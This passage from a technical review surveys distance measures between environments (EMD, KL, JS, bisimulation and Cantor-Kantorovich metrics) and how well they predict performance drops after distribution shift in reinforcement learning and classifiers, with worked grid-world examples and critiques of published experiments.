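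In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for a humanoid robot in several physics simulators at once. They bound the gap for a single simulator by γL/(1 − γ) times its largest EMD from reality at any state and action. In their main theorem, they claim that a mixture of simulators has a gap no larger than the best single simulator's. They assume that the best mixture is strictly closer to reality, in this worst-case sense, than any simulator alone.

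That assumption is stronger than it looks. If the real robot's response to an action is deterministic, the mixture's EMD from it is the weighted average of the simulators' EMDs, so at any one state and action the mixture is no closer to the real robot than the best simulator is. The mixture's largest error can be smaller than every simulator's only if the simulators have their largest errors in different places. For example, if one simulator is 2 centimetres off on stairs and correct on flat ground, and another is the reverse, an equal mixture is 1 centimetre off in both places. The proof also requires the single-simulator bound to be nearly exact, because a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The bound is far from exact when the simulator's errors hardly affect the policy's value.

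Lei and colleagues trained policies on 14 motions in three simulators and tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo. The success rate was 52.8 per cent higher than for training in only one of the three, and the policy also worked on a real robot. These results show that training in several simulators helps, but Lei and colleagues measured only success rates and tracking errors, so we can't tell whether the mixture was closer to MuJoCo in EMD or whether that caused the improvement.

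Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, bound a related quantity in episodes of H steps. At each step they take the expected value of the agent's action under the best subsequent play, compare training with deployment, and add up the differences. The sum counts a reward late in the episode many times over, so it isn't the performance drop. Their bound is

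L_s · H · EMD(starting states) + H² · L_s · (L_p + 1) · EMD(transitions),

where L_s is the slope of the value function and the transition term uses the largest EMD at any state and action. L_p comes from an assumption about compounding. It requires that the EMD between the visited-state distributions grow by at most L_p times the transition EMD at each step. For the ball on the hill, the tenth step alone adds 512 times the one-step error. L_p would have to be at least 512 for ten steps, and about twice as large for each further step. The H² in the formula thus reflects steady growth that the theorem takes as given.

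Their experiments used two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, the environment replaced between 0 and 70 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones, and in deployment it replaced none. In both tasks, the gap in the quality of the agent's actions rose with the replacement rate. Qian and colleagues did not calculate EMD, but the replacement rate is a fair substitute for it within each task. If an action normally has one certain result, replacing it at random with probability q gives an EMD of q times the average distance between the normal and the random result, so doubling q doubles EMD.

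This is evidence that more of the same disturbance does more harm, but it does not test whether EMD can compare different kinds of change. The replacement rate also affected how well each agent learned. Agents trained with 70 per cent random actions had far fewer chances to see the effects of their own choices, so poorer training may explain part of the rise.

### Filtering data by local KL

A more modest use of these measures is to choose which old data to keep. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that can't practise in the changed environment and has only two logs, one of 1 million transitions from training and one of 5,000 from after the change. A single KL value for the whole log wouldn't show where the environments still match. Their method, LoDADA, groups the next states in the new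 log into clusters and assigns old transitions to the nearest cluster, discarding those too far away. It then trains a classifier in each cluster to estimate a local KL. It keeps 90 per cent of the old transitions in clusters with low KL, 80 per cent in the middle group and 70 per cent where KL is high, and gives less weight to individual transitions that look unlike those in the new log.

The accompanying theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy in the changed environment. It assumes that the best policy earns nearly the same return in both environments, with the difference bounded by a function of KL. The theorem therefore assumes the link between KL and return, which a forecaster would most like to see established. The rest of the proof adds the errors from limited data and from filtering.

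Xia and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with gravity or friction multiplied by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. It scored a total of 1,207 over 32 tasks, 15.5 per cent more than the next best method, which scored 1,045. In other tests, they added noise of different strengths to different regions of the old data, and the method beat the next best by 29.3 per cent. This suggests that local estimates help most when the mismatch varies from place to place, although the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the runner-up was a different method in each case.

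Part of LoDADA's performance comes not from the filter but from keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the new log. In tests on one of the robots, it performed poorly without this restriction. Removing individual components or replacing the local classifiers with a simple distance also lowered the total score, so the estimated KL does seem to contribute.

The local KL also mixes changes in behaviour with changes in the environment, as any joint comparison of two logs does. Within a cluster of similar next states, the classifier compares the states and actions that led there, and these depend on how often each policy chose each action. The two logs in the robot tests came from different policies, so some of the measured difference may have come from the policies' behaviour.

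Performance fell little when Xia and colleagues removed up to half of the new log, but it fell more noticeably when only 10 to 20 per cent remained. Filtering also did not help in some tasks with the full log. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with friction at a tenth of normal, LoDADA scored 9.97, while a standard method that used all the old data without adjustment scored 23.69, though with large variation between runs.

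## Distances between whole decision problems

The bounds on performance start from a distance between next-state distributions and then calculate how one-step differences add up over an episode. Another approach includes this accumulation in the distance itself. Transfer learning researchers have tried to use such distances to choose which old task's solution will help most with a new task. This is close to the problem of predicting how hard adaptation will be, and two experiments on grid worlds tested how well the distances work.

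### The bisimulation metric

EMD needs a ground distance between states, and a poor choice can ruin the result. The bisimulation metric supplies its own. Two states are close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to states that are themselves close. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, proposed metrics of this kind so that a learner could group similar states of one environment. A common form is

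d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · EMD( P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a) ) },

where EMD uses d as its ground distance. The definition looks circular, but it has a solution that a computer can find by repetition. It sets every distance to zero, applies the formula to every pair of states, puts the results back into the formula, and continues until they stop changing.

We can do this by hand for a corridor with only two cells. Cell G is the goal, and cell N is next to it, with a wall behind. The robot earns 1 for every step at G and 0 at N, and γ is 0.9. From N, "forward" moves the robot to G with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, while "back" always drives it into the wall, so it stays at N. At G, neither command moves the robot.

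Suppose at first that "forward" is the only command. The rewards at N and G differ by 1. After the command, a robot that started at G is still there, while one that started at N reaches G with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays at N, so the EMD is 0.1 × d(N, G). Repeating the calculation gives d(N, G) = 1, then 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.09, then 1.098, and the values converge to 1/0.91 ≈ 1.099.

The values of the two cells differ by the same amount. A robot at G earns 1 for ever, which is worth 10, and a robot at N can expect 8.901. In general the metric gives an upper limit,

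|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′),

where V* is the highest expected return that any policy achieves from a state.

With "back" included, the limit is loose. This command leaves both robots where they are, so the EMD is the whole of d(N, G), and repeating the calculation gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on up to 10. The distance is about nine times the difference in value, because the maximum in the formula allows for a robot that pushes against the wall for ever. Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer*, list this among the metric's faults. The metric describes the worst case, so two states can have the same best action and still be far apart.

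### Comparing states of two environments

Song, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, applied the same formula to states from different environments, taking the rewards and transitions of s from one environment and those of s′ from the other. They wrote the discount as a constant c between 0 and 1. The two environments must describe their states with the same variables, have actions that correspond one to one, and give the same reward for reaching the same goal.

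In the two-cell corridor, let N′ and G′ be the cells after Change A, which lowers the success rate of "forward" from 0.9 to 0.6. Consider "forward" alone again. From N and N′, both robots reach the goal with probability 0.6 and both stay in place with 0.1. The remaining 0.3 reaches the goal in training but stays in place after the change. This gives

d(N, N′) = 0.9 × [ 0.1 × d(N, N′) + 0.3 × d(G, N′) ].

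The same calculation with a failure rate of 0.4 gives d(G, N′) = 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 1.56. Then d(N, N′) is 0.464, and the value of the cell falls by exactly this much, from 8.901 to 8.438. If "back" is available too, d(G, N′) rises to 10 and d(N, N′) to 2.97, which is more than six times the loss in value.

### From a table of state distances to one number

The calculation gives a table with a row for every state of one environment and a column for every state of the other, but a forecaster usually wants a single number. Song and colleagues point out that a plain average of the table doesn't work, because two identical environments would have a positive distance whenever the states within each environment differ from one another.

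They offer two alternatives. The Hausdorff distance finds, for each state in either environment, the nearest state in the other, and takes the largest of these distances. The alternative is EMD over states. It gives every state of an environment equal weight, uses the table as the ground distance, and finds the cheapest way of matching the states of one environment with those of the other. (The papers call it the Kantorovich distance.)

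Two two-by-two mazes illustrate the difference. In Maze I, the robot starts at S in the top left corner and can reach the goal G in the bottom right corner through R1 at the top right or R2 at the bottom left. In Maze II, an obstacle fills the top right cell, leaving only S′, R′ and G′. The move that reaches the goal earns a reward of 10.

| Maze II \ Maze I | S | R1 | R2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
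| S′ | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| R′ | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| G′ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The Hausdorff distance is 20, the largest value in the table, because R1 has no close counterpart. EMD over states is 8.75, since R1 holds only a quarter of the weight and the other three states have closer matches. EMD is therefore less sensitive than the Hausdorff distance to a single unusual state.

Another, less obvious problem in the table is that R1 and R′ are both one move from the goal, but the distance between them is 20, the same as between a start and a goal. This happens because the last move is "down" from R1 and "right" from R′, and the formula compares only actions with the same name.

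Computing time limits these distances to small problems. When transitions are random, each repetition solves an EMD problem for every action and every pair of states. If both environments grow together, the worst-case time given by Song and colleagues grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, so the computation takes about 32 times as long when that number doubles. When every action has one certain result, EMD is the distance between the two next states, and the computation takes only four times as long. In both cases, the method needs a list of all states and the exact transition probabilities and rewards, which an engineer rarely has for the changed environment.

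Song and colleagues used their distances to choose an old task, then copied its learned values to similar states in the new task. They report that this took over a third fewer episodes to reach the best policy. The gain depends on the copying method as well as the choice of task, so it isn't direct evidence that the distances predict the benefit.

### Guarantees for the generalised metric

For years, researchers used the two-environment version without proving that it behaves like a distance. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove that a generalised form is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality across three environments, and bounds the difference between the best achievable values in two environments just as the original metric does in one. They also show that when rewards are equal and transitions differ by a total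 variation of at most ε, the distance between a state and its counterpart is at most γRε/(1 − γ)², the same expression as in the simulation lemma.

Their definition also pairs each action with the closest action in the other environment, rather than the one with the same name, and takes the largest of the resulting distances. The environments can therefore have different sets of actions. The metric in the earlier conference version, *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), required both environments to have the same set of actions.

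This makes a great difference for Change C, which swaps the two commands. In the two-cell corridor, the 2016 distance between N and N′ is 8.9, which is the entire return that the old policy loses. The generalised distance is 0, because "back" now does exactly what "forward" did. A distance of 0 correctly reflects that relearning could recover everything, but not that the robot will fail on the first day.

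The main theorem for forecasters limits the regret of a transferred policy. If the policy was the best in training, and if someone has translated its actions into the closest ones after the change, then

regret ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (largest distance between a state and its counterpart).

For Change C, both sides of the bound are zero, but only if the robot already knows about the swap. A more general version of the bound adds a term for badly translated actions, which is large if the robot keeps its old commands. For Change A in the two-cell corridor, the bound is 20 × 2.97, or about 59, although regret cannot exceed 10 and is actually 0. Tao and colleagues warn that their bounds may become uninformative as γ approaches 1.

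They also describe a version for a fixed policy, which averages rewards and transitions over the actions the policy chooses instead of using the worst action. The resulting distance is an upper bound on the change in that policy's value, and therefore on its performance drop. For a robot that always commands "forward", this version avoids the wall problem and gives the exact loss of 0.464 for Change A.

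The number of recorded transitions needed is another obstacle. Tao and colleagues derive a number that is sufficient for each state-action pair, and it grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). With 20 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the distance can be at most 10, and their formula gives about six million transitions per pair to estimate it to within 1 with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, so far fewer may be enough in practice.

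In tests on random environments with 20 states and five actions, using 100 pairs of environments for each of three discount factors, the regret bound was always above the actual regret. The distance of Song and colleagues was sometimes below the regret. Without its division by 1 − γ, the bound is just twice the paper's own distance. This smaller value was also above the regret in every trial and was much closer to it, but nobody has proved that it is always above the regret.

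Their most practical test used a real wireless network serving a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. From recorded data they built hundreds of candidate simulators, calculated each one's distance from the real network over a subset of well-recorded states, and trained an agent in each. On the real network, agents from more distant simulators lost more throughput compared with the best policy, and the researchers describe the relation as strong and roughly linear. A simpler measure based on total variation showed the same trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly.

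This is better evidence than the bounds because it compares a calculated distance with a measured loss on real equipment. However, all the simulators were models of the same network, learned from its own data. The result is therefore more reliable for choosing among such models than for comparing different kinds of change, such as a broken motor and a slippery floor.

### One hundred grid worlds with one difference

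*A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (Banse, Renganathan and Jungers, 2024) compares whole trajectories instead of states. The distance between two trajectories depends only on the step at which they first differ, and halves with each additional step they share before that point. The distance between two environments is the EMD between their distributions of trajectories under chosen policies, with this trajectory distance as the ground distance.

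The definition covers infinite trajectories, but cutting them off after N steps changes the result by at most 2^(−N). Banse and colleagues used N = 8, for an error of at most 0.004. They also give a formula that computes the distance for each length from the distance for the previous one, which avoids solving a large transport problem. With 100 cells, a robot that can only move to neighbouring cells can follow only a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁶ sequences of eight states.

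This distance ignores rewards and how far apart cells are. A robot thrown back five cells leaves the old trajectory at the same step as one thrown back a single cell, so at that step the distance does not distinguish between the two values of k in Change B. The distance also gives little weight to later differences, because the weight of a difference between trajectories halves with each step. By comparison, with the discount factor of 0.95 that Banse and colleagues used for learning, a reward takes about 14 steps to lose half its weight.

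Their target was a grid of 10 by 10 cells with a reward of 10 at the goal. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.5 and in each of the other three with probability 1/6. They created 100 source environments that differed from the target only in the success rate, which they drew at random between 0 and 1. For each source they

- trained an agent and kept its policy and its table of action values,
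- calculated the distance between source and target with that policy running in both, and
- started a new learner in the target with the old table and measured the jumpstart.

All sources with a success rate above 0.5 helped, whatever their distance from the target. Their agents had learned which way to go, and that direction was still the best one when moves failed more often. Among sources with a success rate below 0.5, the jumpstart fell as the distance grew. Banse and colleagues call the correlation strong, but show it in a plot and give no coefficient.

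Part of the relation below 0.5 probably arises because the most distant sources train the agent to choose actions differently from the nearer ones. At a success rate of 0.25, all four directions are equally likely and the choice of action has no effect. Below 0.25, the chosen direction is the least likely one, so the agent does best by choosing the direction it needs to avoid. An agent trained this way starts in the target by choosing the wrong directions.

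Since only one number varied, the experiment can't show that this distance is better than a simpler one, such as the plain difference between the success rates, which would rank the sources below 0.5 in much the same order. The experiment does show that even in this simple case, distance alone is not enough to predict whether a source will do harm, because a source on one side of the target can be harmless while an equally distant source on the other side is harmful.

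### One hundred mazes in each of eight conditions

Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a harder test. Each source was a maze with its own random obstacles, and the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. They varied the grid size (9 by 9 or 13 by 13), the reward at the goal (1 or 100), and whether the sources could have their start and goal in different corners from the target's. This made eight conditions, each with one target and 100 sources.

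The paper's own distance, SS2, calculates two tables of distances together, one between states and one between actions. The distance between two actions is a weighted sum of their difference in reward and the EMD between their next states. The distance between two states depends on how well their actions can be matched, regardless of what the actions are called. A grid cell from which "down" reaches the goal can therefore be close to one from which "right" does.

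They trained an agent in each source and used its action values to initialize the value table of a learner in the target. One method copies the values of the nearest source state, and another takes a weighted average over several. With SS2, either method can also translate the actions. They scored each learner by the number of episodes it completed in its first 2,500 steps, as a percentage of what a perfect agent would complete, and averaged the scores over 50 trials.

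To test whether the distances predict how well transfer works, they reduced each table of state distances to one number in two ways, with EMD over states and with the Hausdorff distance, and correlated each result with the scores. A useful distance should have a strongly negative correlation, since sources farther away should help less. The table shows the best transfer method for each distance, using the EMD reduction. The first four rows use a reward of 100.

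| Mazes | SS2: average score | SS2: correlation | 2016 distance: average score | 2016 distance: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 86.6 | 0.15 | 46.2 | −0.38 |
| 9 by 9, rotated | 87.2 | 0.24 | 37.5 | −0.39 |
| 13 by 13 | 83.8 | 0.15 | 14.4 | −0.06 |
| 13 by 13, rotated | 84.5 | −0.14 | 16.6 | −0.26 |
| All eight conditions | 85.7 | 0.10 | 28.6 | 0.12 |

The state-by-state distances clearly helped transfer. SS2 with translated actions brought learners to about 85 per cent of the best possible score in every condition. When Ashcraft and colleagues treated all source states as equally distant, the better of the two methods reached 4 to 11 per cent.

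The single numbers were not useful for prediction. Across all eight conditions, no combination of distance, reduction and transfer method had a correlation below −0.09. The distance of Song and colleagues did somewhat better in the small mazes. With 100 sources, chance produces correlations beyond ±0.2 only about one time in twenty, so the correlation of −0.39 there is probably real, but accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The strongest correlation, −0.49, came from a method that reached less than 3 per cent of the best score, so it mostly reflects small differences between poor results.

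### Why the two experiments disagree

In Banse and colleagues' experiment, sources could differ from the target in only one way, and within each half of the range a larger difference was always more of the same kind of change. A maze can differ by having an extra wall on the best route, a missing wall in a corner, or a goal in another place. These changes may add equally to the distance but affect learning quite differently. The maze experiment is therefore closer to the situation of a forecaster who doesn't know what will change.

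The choice of reward distorts the pooled results for the 2016 distance. Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies this distance by 100, but Ashcraft and colleagues found no effect of the reward on transfer in a statistical test. Suppose two sources at distances 1 and 3 score 50 and 30, and two others differ from them only in having rewards 100 times as large, which puts them at distances 100 and 300 with the same scores. The correlation between distance and score is −1 within each pair but only −0.42 across all four. A forecaster should therefore put rewards on a common scale before pooling tasks.

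That can't explain SS2, which requires rewards between 0 and 1 from the start. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that its best transfer method may have worked too well. In the small mazes without rotation, the scores of the 100 sources averaged 86.6 with a standard deviation of only 2.0, which left little variation for any distance to predict. Such a ceiling is plausible there, but in the large mazes the standard deviation was about 16 and the correlation was no better.

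They mostly blame the reduction to one number, since the full table evidently contains useful information. The transfer methods and the prediction also use the table differently. To copy values, a learner only needs to know which source state is nearest. If every distance in the table rose by 0.1, the nearest state would stay the same and transfer would work as before, but EMD over states would rise by 0.1. A table can therefore be excellent for matching states even if its overall level is a poor predictor of how much transfer helps.

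EMD over states also gives a remote corner of the maze the same weight as a cell on the best route. Banse and colleagues avoided this by following the policy they meant to transfer, so only places it was likely to visit affected their distance. An engineer defining the maze can represent a blocked move as an action that leaves the agent in place, or omit it from the list of actions. The agent behaves the same in both cases, but Ashcraft and colleagues found that the choice significantly affects the similarity values.

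The two experiments also measured different benefits. The jumpstart reflects how well an agent performs before it has learned anything in the new environment, while a score over 2,500 steps includes early learning, which can make up for a poor start.

### A distance learned from samples

A table of distances requires complete knowledge of both environments. In *An Automated Measure of MDP Similarity for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues use recorded transitions instead. They train a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that learns to reproduce its input, on transitions from the source, then pass transitions from the target through it. Their measure, RBDist, is the average straight-line distance between each target transition and its reproduction.

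Bou Ammar and colleagues tested RBDist on three standard control tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a weak car up a hill by rocking back and forth. They varied quantities such as damping, pole length and the mass of the car to put each system into one of three phases, from strong oscillation to none. They used 50 versions of the task from each phase, with a strongly oscillating version as the reference. In the pendulum task, RBDist was smallest for other versions with strong oscillation, larger for those with medium oscillation, and largest for the damped ones. The jumpstart was larger for versions closer to the reference, and Bou Ammar and colleagues conclude that RBDist can predict it.

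The design makes a correlation easy to obtain, because the three phases need quite different control policies. A measure that only distinguished the phases would also correlate with the jumpstart over all 150 versions. A stronger test would be to check whether RBDist ranks the versions within one phase correctly. The measure also uses only states, actions and next states, so it can't detect a change in rewards alone. Its straight-line distances depend on the units of each feature. *An Automated Measure of Similarity for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a poster on the same work by Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues (2014), leaves the time to reach a threshold and final performance to future research.

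### Structure-based and performance-based similarity

All the distances above compare two environments' transitions, rewards or both. In *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, Visús, García and Fernández (2021) call such measures model-based and distinguish them from performance-based measures, which compare what agents have learned in the two environments, or how much experience in one helps an agent in the other.

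Mahmud and colleagues' distance is of this second kind. It measures how far one environment's best policy, when run in the other environment, falls short of the best policy there. Change A has a distance of 0, since "forward" remains the best command, and Change C has a very large one. The generalised metric of Tao and colleagues ranks these two changes the opposite way, with a positive distance for Change A and 0 for Change C. The rankings differ because the generalised metric gives an upper limit on the change in the best achievable return, while the policy-based distance measures what relearning could gain.

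Mahmud and colleagues argue that policies are the better basis for comparison, because tasks with similar values have similar policies, but tasks with similar policies can have different values. This holds for action values, which give the worth of each command separately. Change C is a counterexample for state values, because every cell keeps its value while the best command in it reverses.

Performance-based measures come too late to guide the choice of a source task. Visús and colleagues explain that the gain from transfer gives the most accurate similarity, but it can be measured only after the new task has been learned. Structure-based measures are available beforehand if enough is known about the new environment. However, Visús and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee that the most similar old task is similar enough to help. They also expect no single measure to be best for every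 problem, because a measure's success depends on the transfer method that uses it. The maze results are consistent with this: copying from the nearest state worked better than averaging in all eight conditions with SS2, but averaging worked better with the 2016 distance.

A compromise is to measure performance during the first episodes in the new environment. Mahmud and colleagues treat each old policy as one option and learning from scratch as another, try the options in turn, and increasingly favour whichever yields the most reward. This guarantees that the agent never does much worse than it would by learning from scratch. However, the agent loses some reward during the trials, and with many old policies the trials take too long. Mahmud and colleagues therefore first use their distance to group the old tasks, and keep one representative policy from each group. They can calculate the distance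 between old tasks without any forecast, because the best policies for those tasks are already known.

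## Predicting how far performance falls before any relearning

Few experiments have compared a calculated distance between environments with an agent's drop in performance, and the grid-world transfer tests disagreed. Researchers have much more evidence about classifiers, models that label each input, for example by marking a camera image of an aisle "clear" or "blocked". When a classifier trained on data from P runs unchanged on data from Q, its loss of accuracy corresponds to the agent's drop in performance.

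The analogy is imperfect because an agent's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect its next input. A small loss of accuracy can therefore cause a large loss of return. Suppose a robot classifies 100 images on each journey and any mistake ends the journey. If accuracy falls from 99 to 97 per cent and mistakes are independent, the share of completed journeys falls from 37 to 5 per cent.

### A bound on the error rate after a change

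Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on a classifier's error rate in a changed environment. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method can choose from. Every classifier h in H then obeys

error of h in Q ≤ error of h in P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The divergence d covers only those differences between P and Q that affect how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. Any two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one environment than in the other, and ½ d is the largest such gap for any pair. Each classifier in H also has an error rate in P and another in Q, and λ is the lowest sum of the two that any classifier in H achieves.

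The proof uses the classifier with this lowest sum, h*. Wherever h is wrong in Q, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in Q is at most ½ d higher than in P. They can disagree in P only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Restricting the comparison to H can make ½ d much smaller than total variation. In the earlier example of a uniform distribution and a rippled one, total variation is about 0.32 however many ripples there are. Suppose every classifier in H gives one label below some cut-off and the other above it. Two such classifiers disagree only between their cut-offs, so ½ d is the largest difference in the probability of a single interval. That difference is 0.32 for one ripple but only 0.0032 for a hundred, because gains and losses cancel over a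 longer interval. Similarly, if a robot brakes whenever its sensor reads less than a metre, only the share of readings below one metre affects how often it brakes.

An engineer can estimate ½ d without labels by training a second classifier to tell inputs from P and Q apart. As with total variation, the estimate is 2 × accuracy − 1, but this classifier can separate inputs only by whether some pair of classifiers in H disagrees on them. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error. For linear classifiers with ten features and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each environment, this term alone is 0.60 at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing it to 0.10 takes about half a million inputs from each. *ODD* (2025) notes that divergences are so hard to estimate that such bounds seldom give a usable figure for performance.

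The other unknown is λ, which nobody can calculate without labels from the changed environment. If λ is small, the divergence alone may predict the error well. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this on models that predict concepts people can name and then base their answer on those concepts. When only the inputs changed, the estimated divergence correlated above 0.9 with the actual error. However, the domains ranged from matched pairs, with divergences near zero, to one that always had the highest divergence and error. Such extremes make a high correlation easier to obtain.

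### Identical inputs with reversed labels

A change can make every answer wrong without altering the inputs. Suppose a robot has to decide whether an aisle is open by looking at a lamp above it, which is green or red equally often. In training, green means open and red means closed. After the change, the meanings are reversed. There are only four possible rules for turning the lamp's color into an answer.

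| Rule | Error in training | Error after the change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open if green | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open if red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always closed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lamps are green as often as before, so d is zero, and so are KL, JS and EMD between the old and new inputs. The lowest sum in the table is 1, so λ is 1. For the rule learned in training, the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals its error rate after the change. An engineer who assumed λ was small would have predicted no loss. This is a pure concept shift, so detecting it requires comparing outcomes for the same input before and after the change.

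Change C is similar for an agent. At the start of an episode, the robot's position reading is the same as in training, but the correct command is now the opposite one. Unlike the classifier, the agent observes the result of each action, so a few recorded commands are enough to reveal Change C. The classifier's reversal can't be detected from unlabelled lamp images, however many there are.

### Correlations in language tasks

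In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) tested how well 12 measures tracked the drop in performance when a language model moved from one kind of text to another, using 130 such cases. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to label parts of speech, find names, and judge whether reviews were positive. They calculated KL and JS from the frequencies of 10,000 common words, and the Wasserstein distance from DistilBERT's internal representations of sentences. The table shows how five of the measures correlated with the drop.

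| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
| JS | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| Classifier that separates the two domains | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

If these are ordinary linear correlations, JS accounts for about half of the variation in the drop for reviews, but only 17 per cent for parts of speech and 23 per cent for names. These figures also rest on less evidence than 130 independent cases would provide, because many of the cases share a kind of text. The part-of-speech task had eight kinds of text, which make 56 ordered pairs, so one unusual kind affects 14 pairs.

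The table is also a poor test of JS against Wasserstein distance, because JS was calculated from word counts and Wasserstein distance from a neural representation. Kashyap and colleagues found so much overlap between their datasets that the datasets hardly counted as separate domains. They also warn that other factors, such as different label proportions, may have affected the correlations.

### Drops caused by a harder task

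A classifier can also lose accuracy simply because the new task is harder for every model. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 in its own domain and 75 in two others. In one of these, a model trained there would score 80, so the newcomer is only 5 points behind it. In the other, a model trained there would score 70, so the newcomer is 5 points ahead. Both moves look like a loss of 15 points. To separate the two causes, Calderon and colleagues write

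source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty.

The source drop is the old model's loss in score compared with its score in the old domain, 15 in both cases. The target drop is its shortfall against a model trained in the new domain, 5 in the first case and −5 in the second. The difference in difficulty is the old model's score in the old domain minus the new model's score in the new domain, 10 and 20. The target drop and the difference in difficulty correspond, respectively, to the parts of a performance drop that relearning could and could not recover. Calderon and colleagues use the score of a real trained model instead of the highest achievable return, so the target drop can be negative.

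They measured both drops in more than 14,000 moves between domains, with 21 models and seven tasks. Like Kashyap and colleagues, they calculated JS from word frequencies. The table gives the average rank correlations for models that had received further training on one domain.

| Task | Average drop, points | JS and source drop | JS and target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
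| Inference between sentences | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Opinions on particular features | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Answering questions | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Writing questions | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Summaries | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Titles | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

JS tracked the target drop better than the source drop in all seven tasks, though only slightly in some. This is partly because JS is the same from A to B as from B to A, while the difference in difficulty changes sign when the direction reverses. If a set of experiments includes both directions of every pair, the correlation between JS and the difference in difficulty is exactly zero. The source drop includes this difference, so JS can't track that part of it, however accurate the estimate of JS.

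The same holds for EMD and total variation, and for agents. An agent that moves from the training corridor to Change A takes 5 more steps on average, and one that moves in the opposite direction takes 5 fewer, yet JS is 0.063 nats in both cases. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of how hard the changed environment is, such as the score of a planning program in a simulator of that environment or the score of a skilled human operator.

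The difficulty of the new domain can be a better predictor of a moved model's score than its score in the original domain. In five of the seven tasks, the moved model's score had a correlation of 0.68 or more with the score of a model trained in the new domain. Across all seven tasks, the correlation between the moved model's score and its original-domain score was between −0.28 and 0.31.

Calderon and colleagues also tested large language models, including GPT-4, on questions from one domain after giving them four examples from another in the prompt, with no further training. The average drops were at most 3.4 points, and the correlation of JS with either drop never exceeded 0.26. The team computed JS only between the test questions and the domain of the examples, leaving out the much larger body of text the models had learned from.

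These language models are several generations old, so the size of their performance drops is weak evidence about current systems, but the symmetry argument applies to any model.

### Shifts that do no harm

A large divergence can also leave accuracy unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports shifts in income and hospital readmission data that didn't harm the predictions of foundation models for tabular data. Total variation measures only the size of a shift, so it can't distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one. The paper proposes a second signal that estimates the loss of accuracy directly, and uses the measure of shift only to confirm that the data has changed.

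KL and JS are often used to answer the simpler question of whether the inputs have changed. They are among the baselines in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), which fits a normal distribution to each dataset before calculating KL. For JS it also fits one to the mixture, and this approximation can exceed ln 2, the maximum possible value of JS. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 10 apart, the approximation gives 1.63 nats, although the true value is close to 0.69.

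A divergence measure can account for how much a shift harms the model by giving more weight to the features the model relies on most. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates a divergence for each feature and averages them, using the model's feature importances as weights. For example, a robot's obstacle detector might have an importance of 0.9 for depth and 0.1 for brightness. If the divergence is 0.02 for depth and 0.50 for brightness, the plain average is 0.26 and the weighted average is 0.068.

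The weighting removes much of the false alarm caused by a change in lighting. But the method compares one feature at a time, so it can miss changes in how features vary together. It also gives zero for the reversed lamps, because the colour the robot relies on is as common as before. So the paper's claim that a shift affects performance only through the features a model relies on is true only while those features keep the same relation to the right answer.

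### Estimates from the model's own answers

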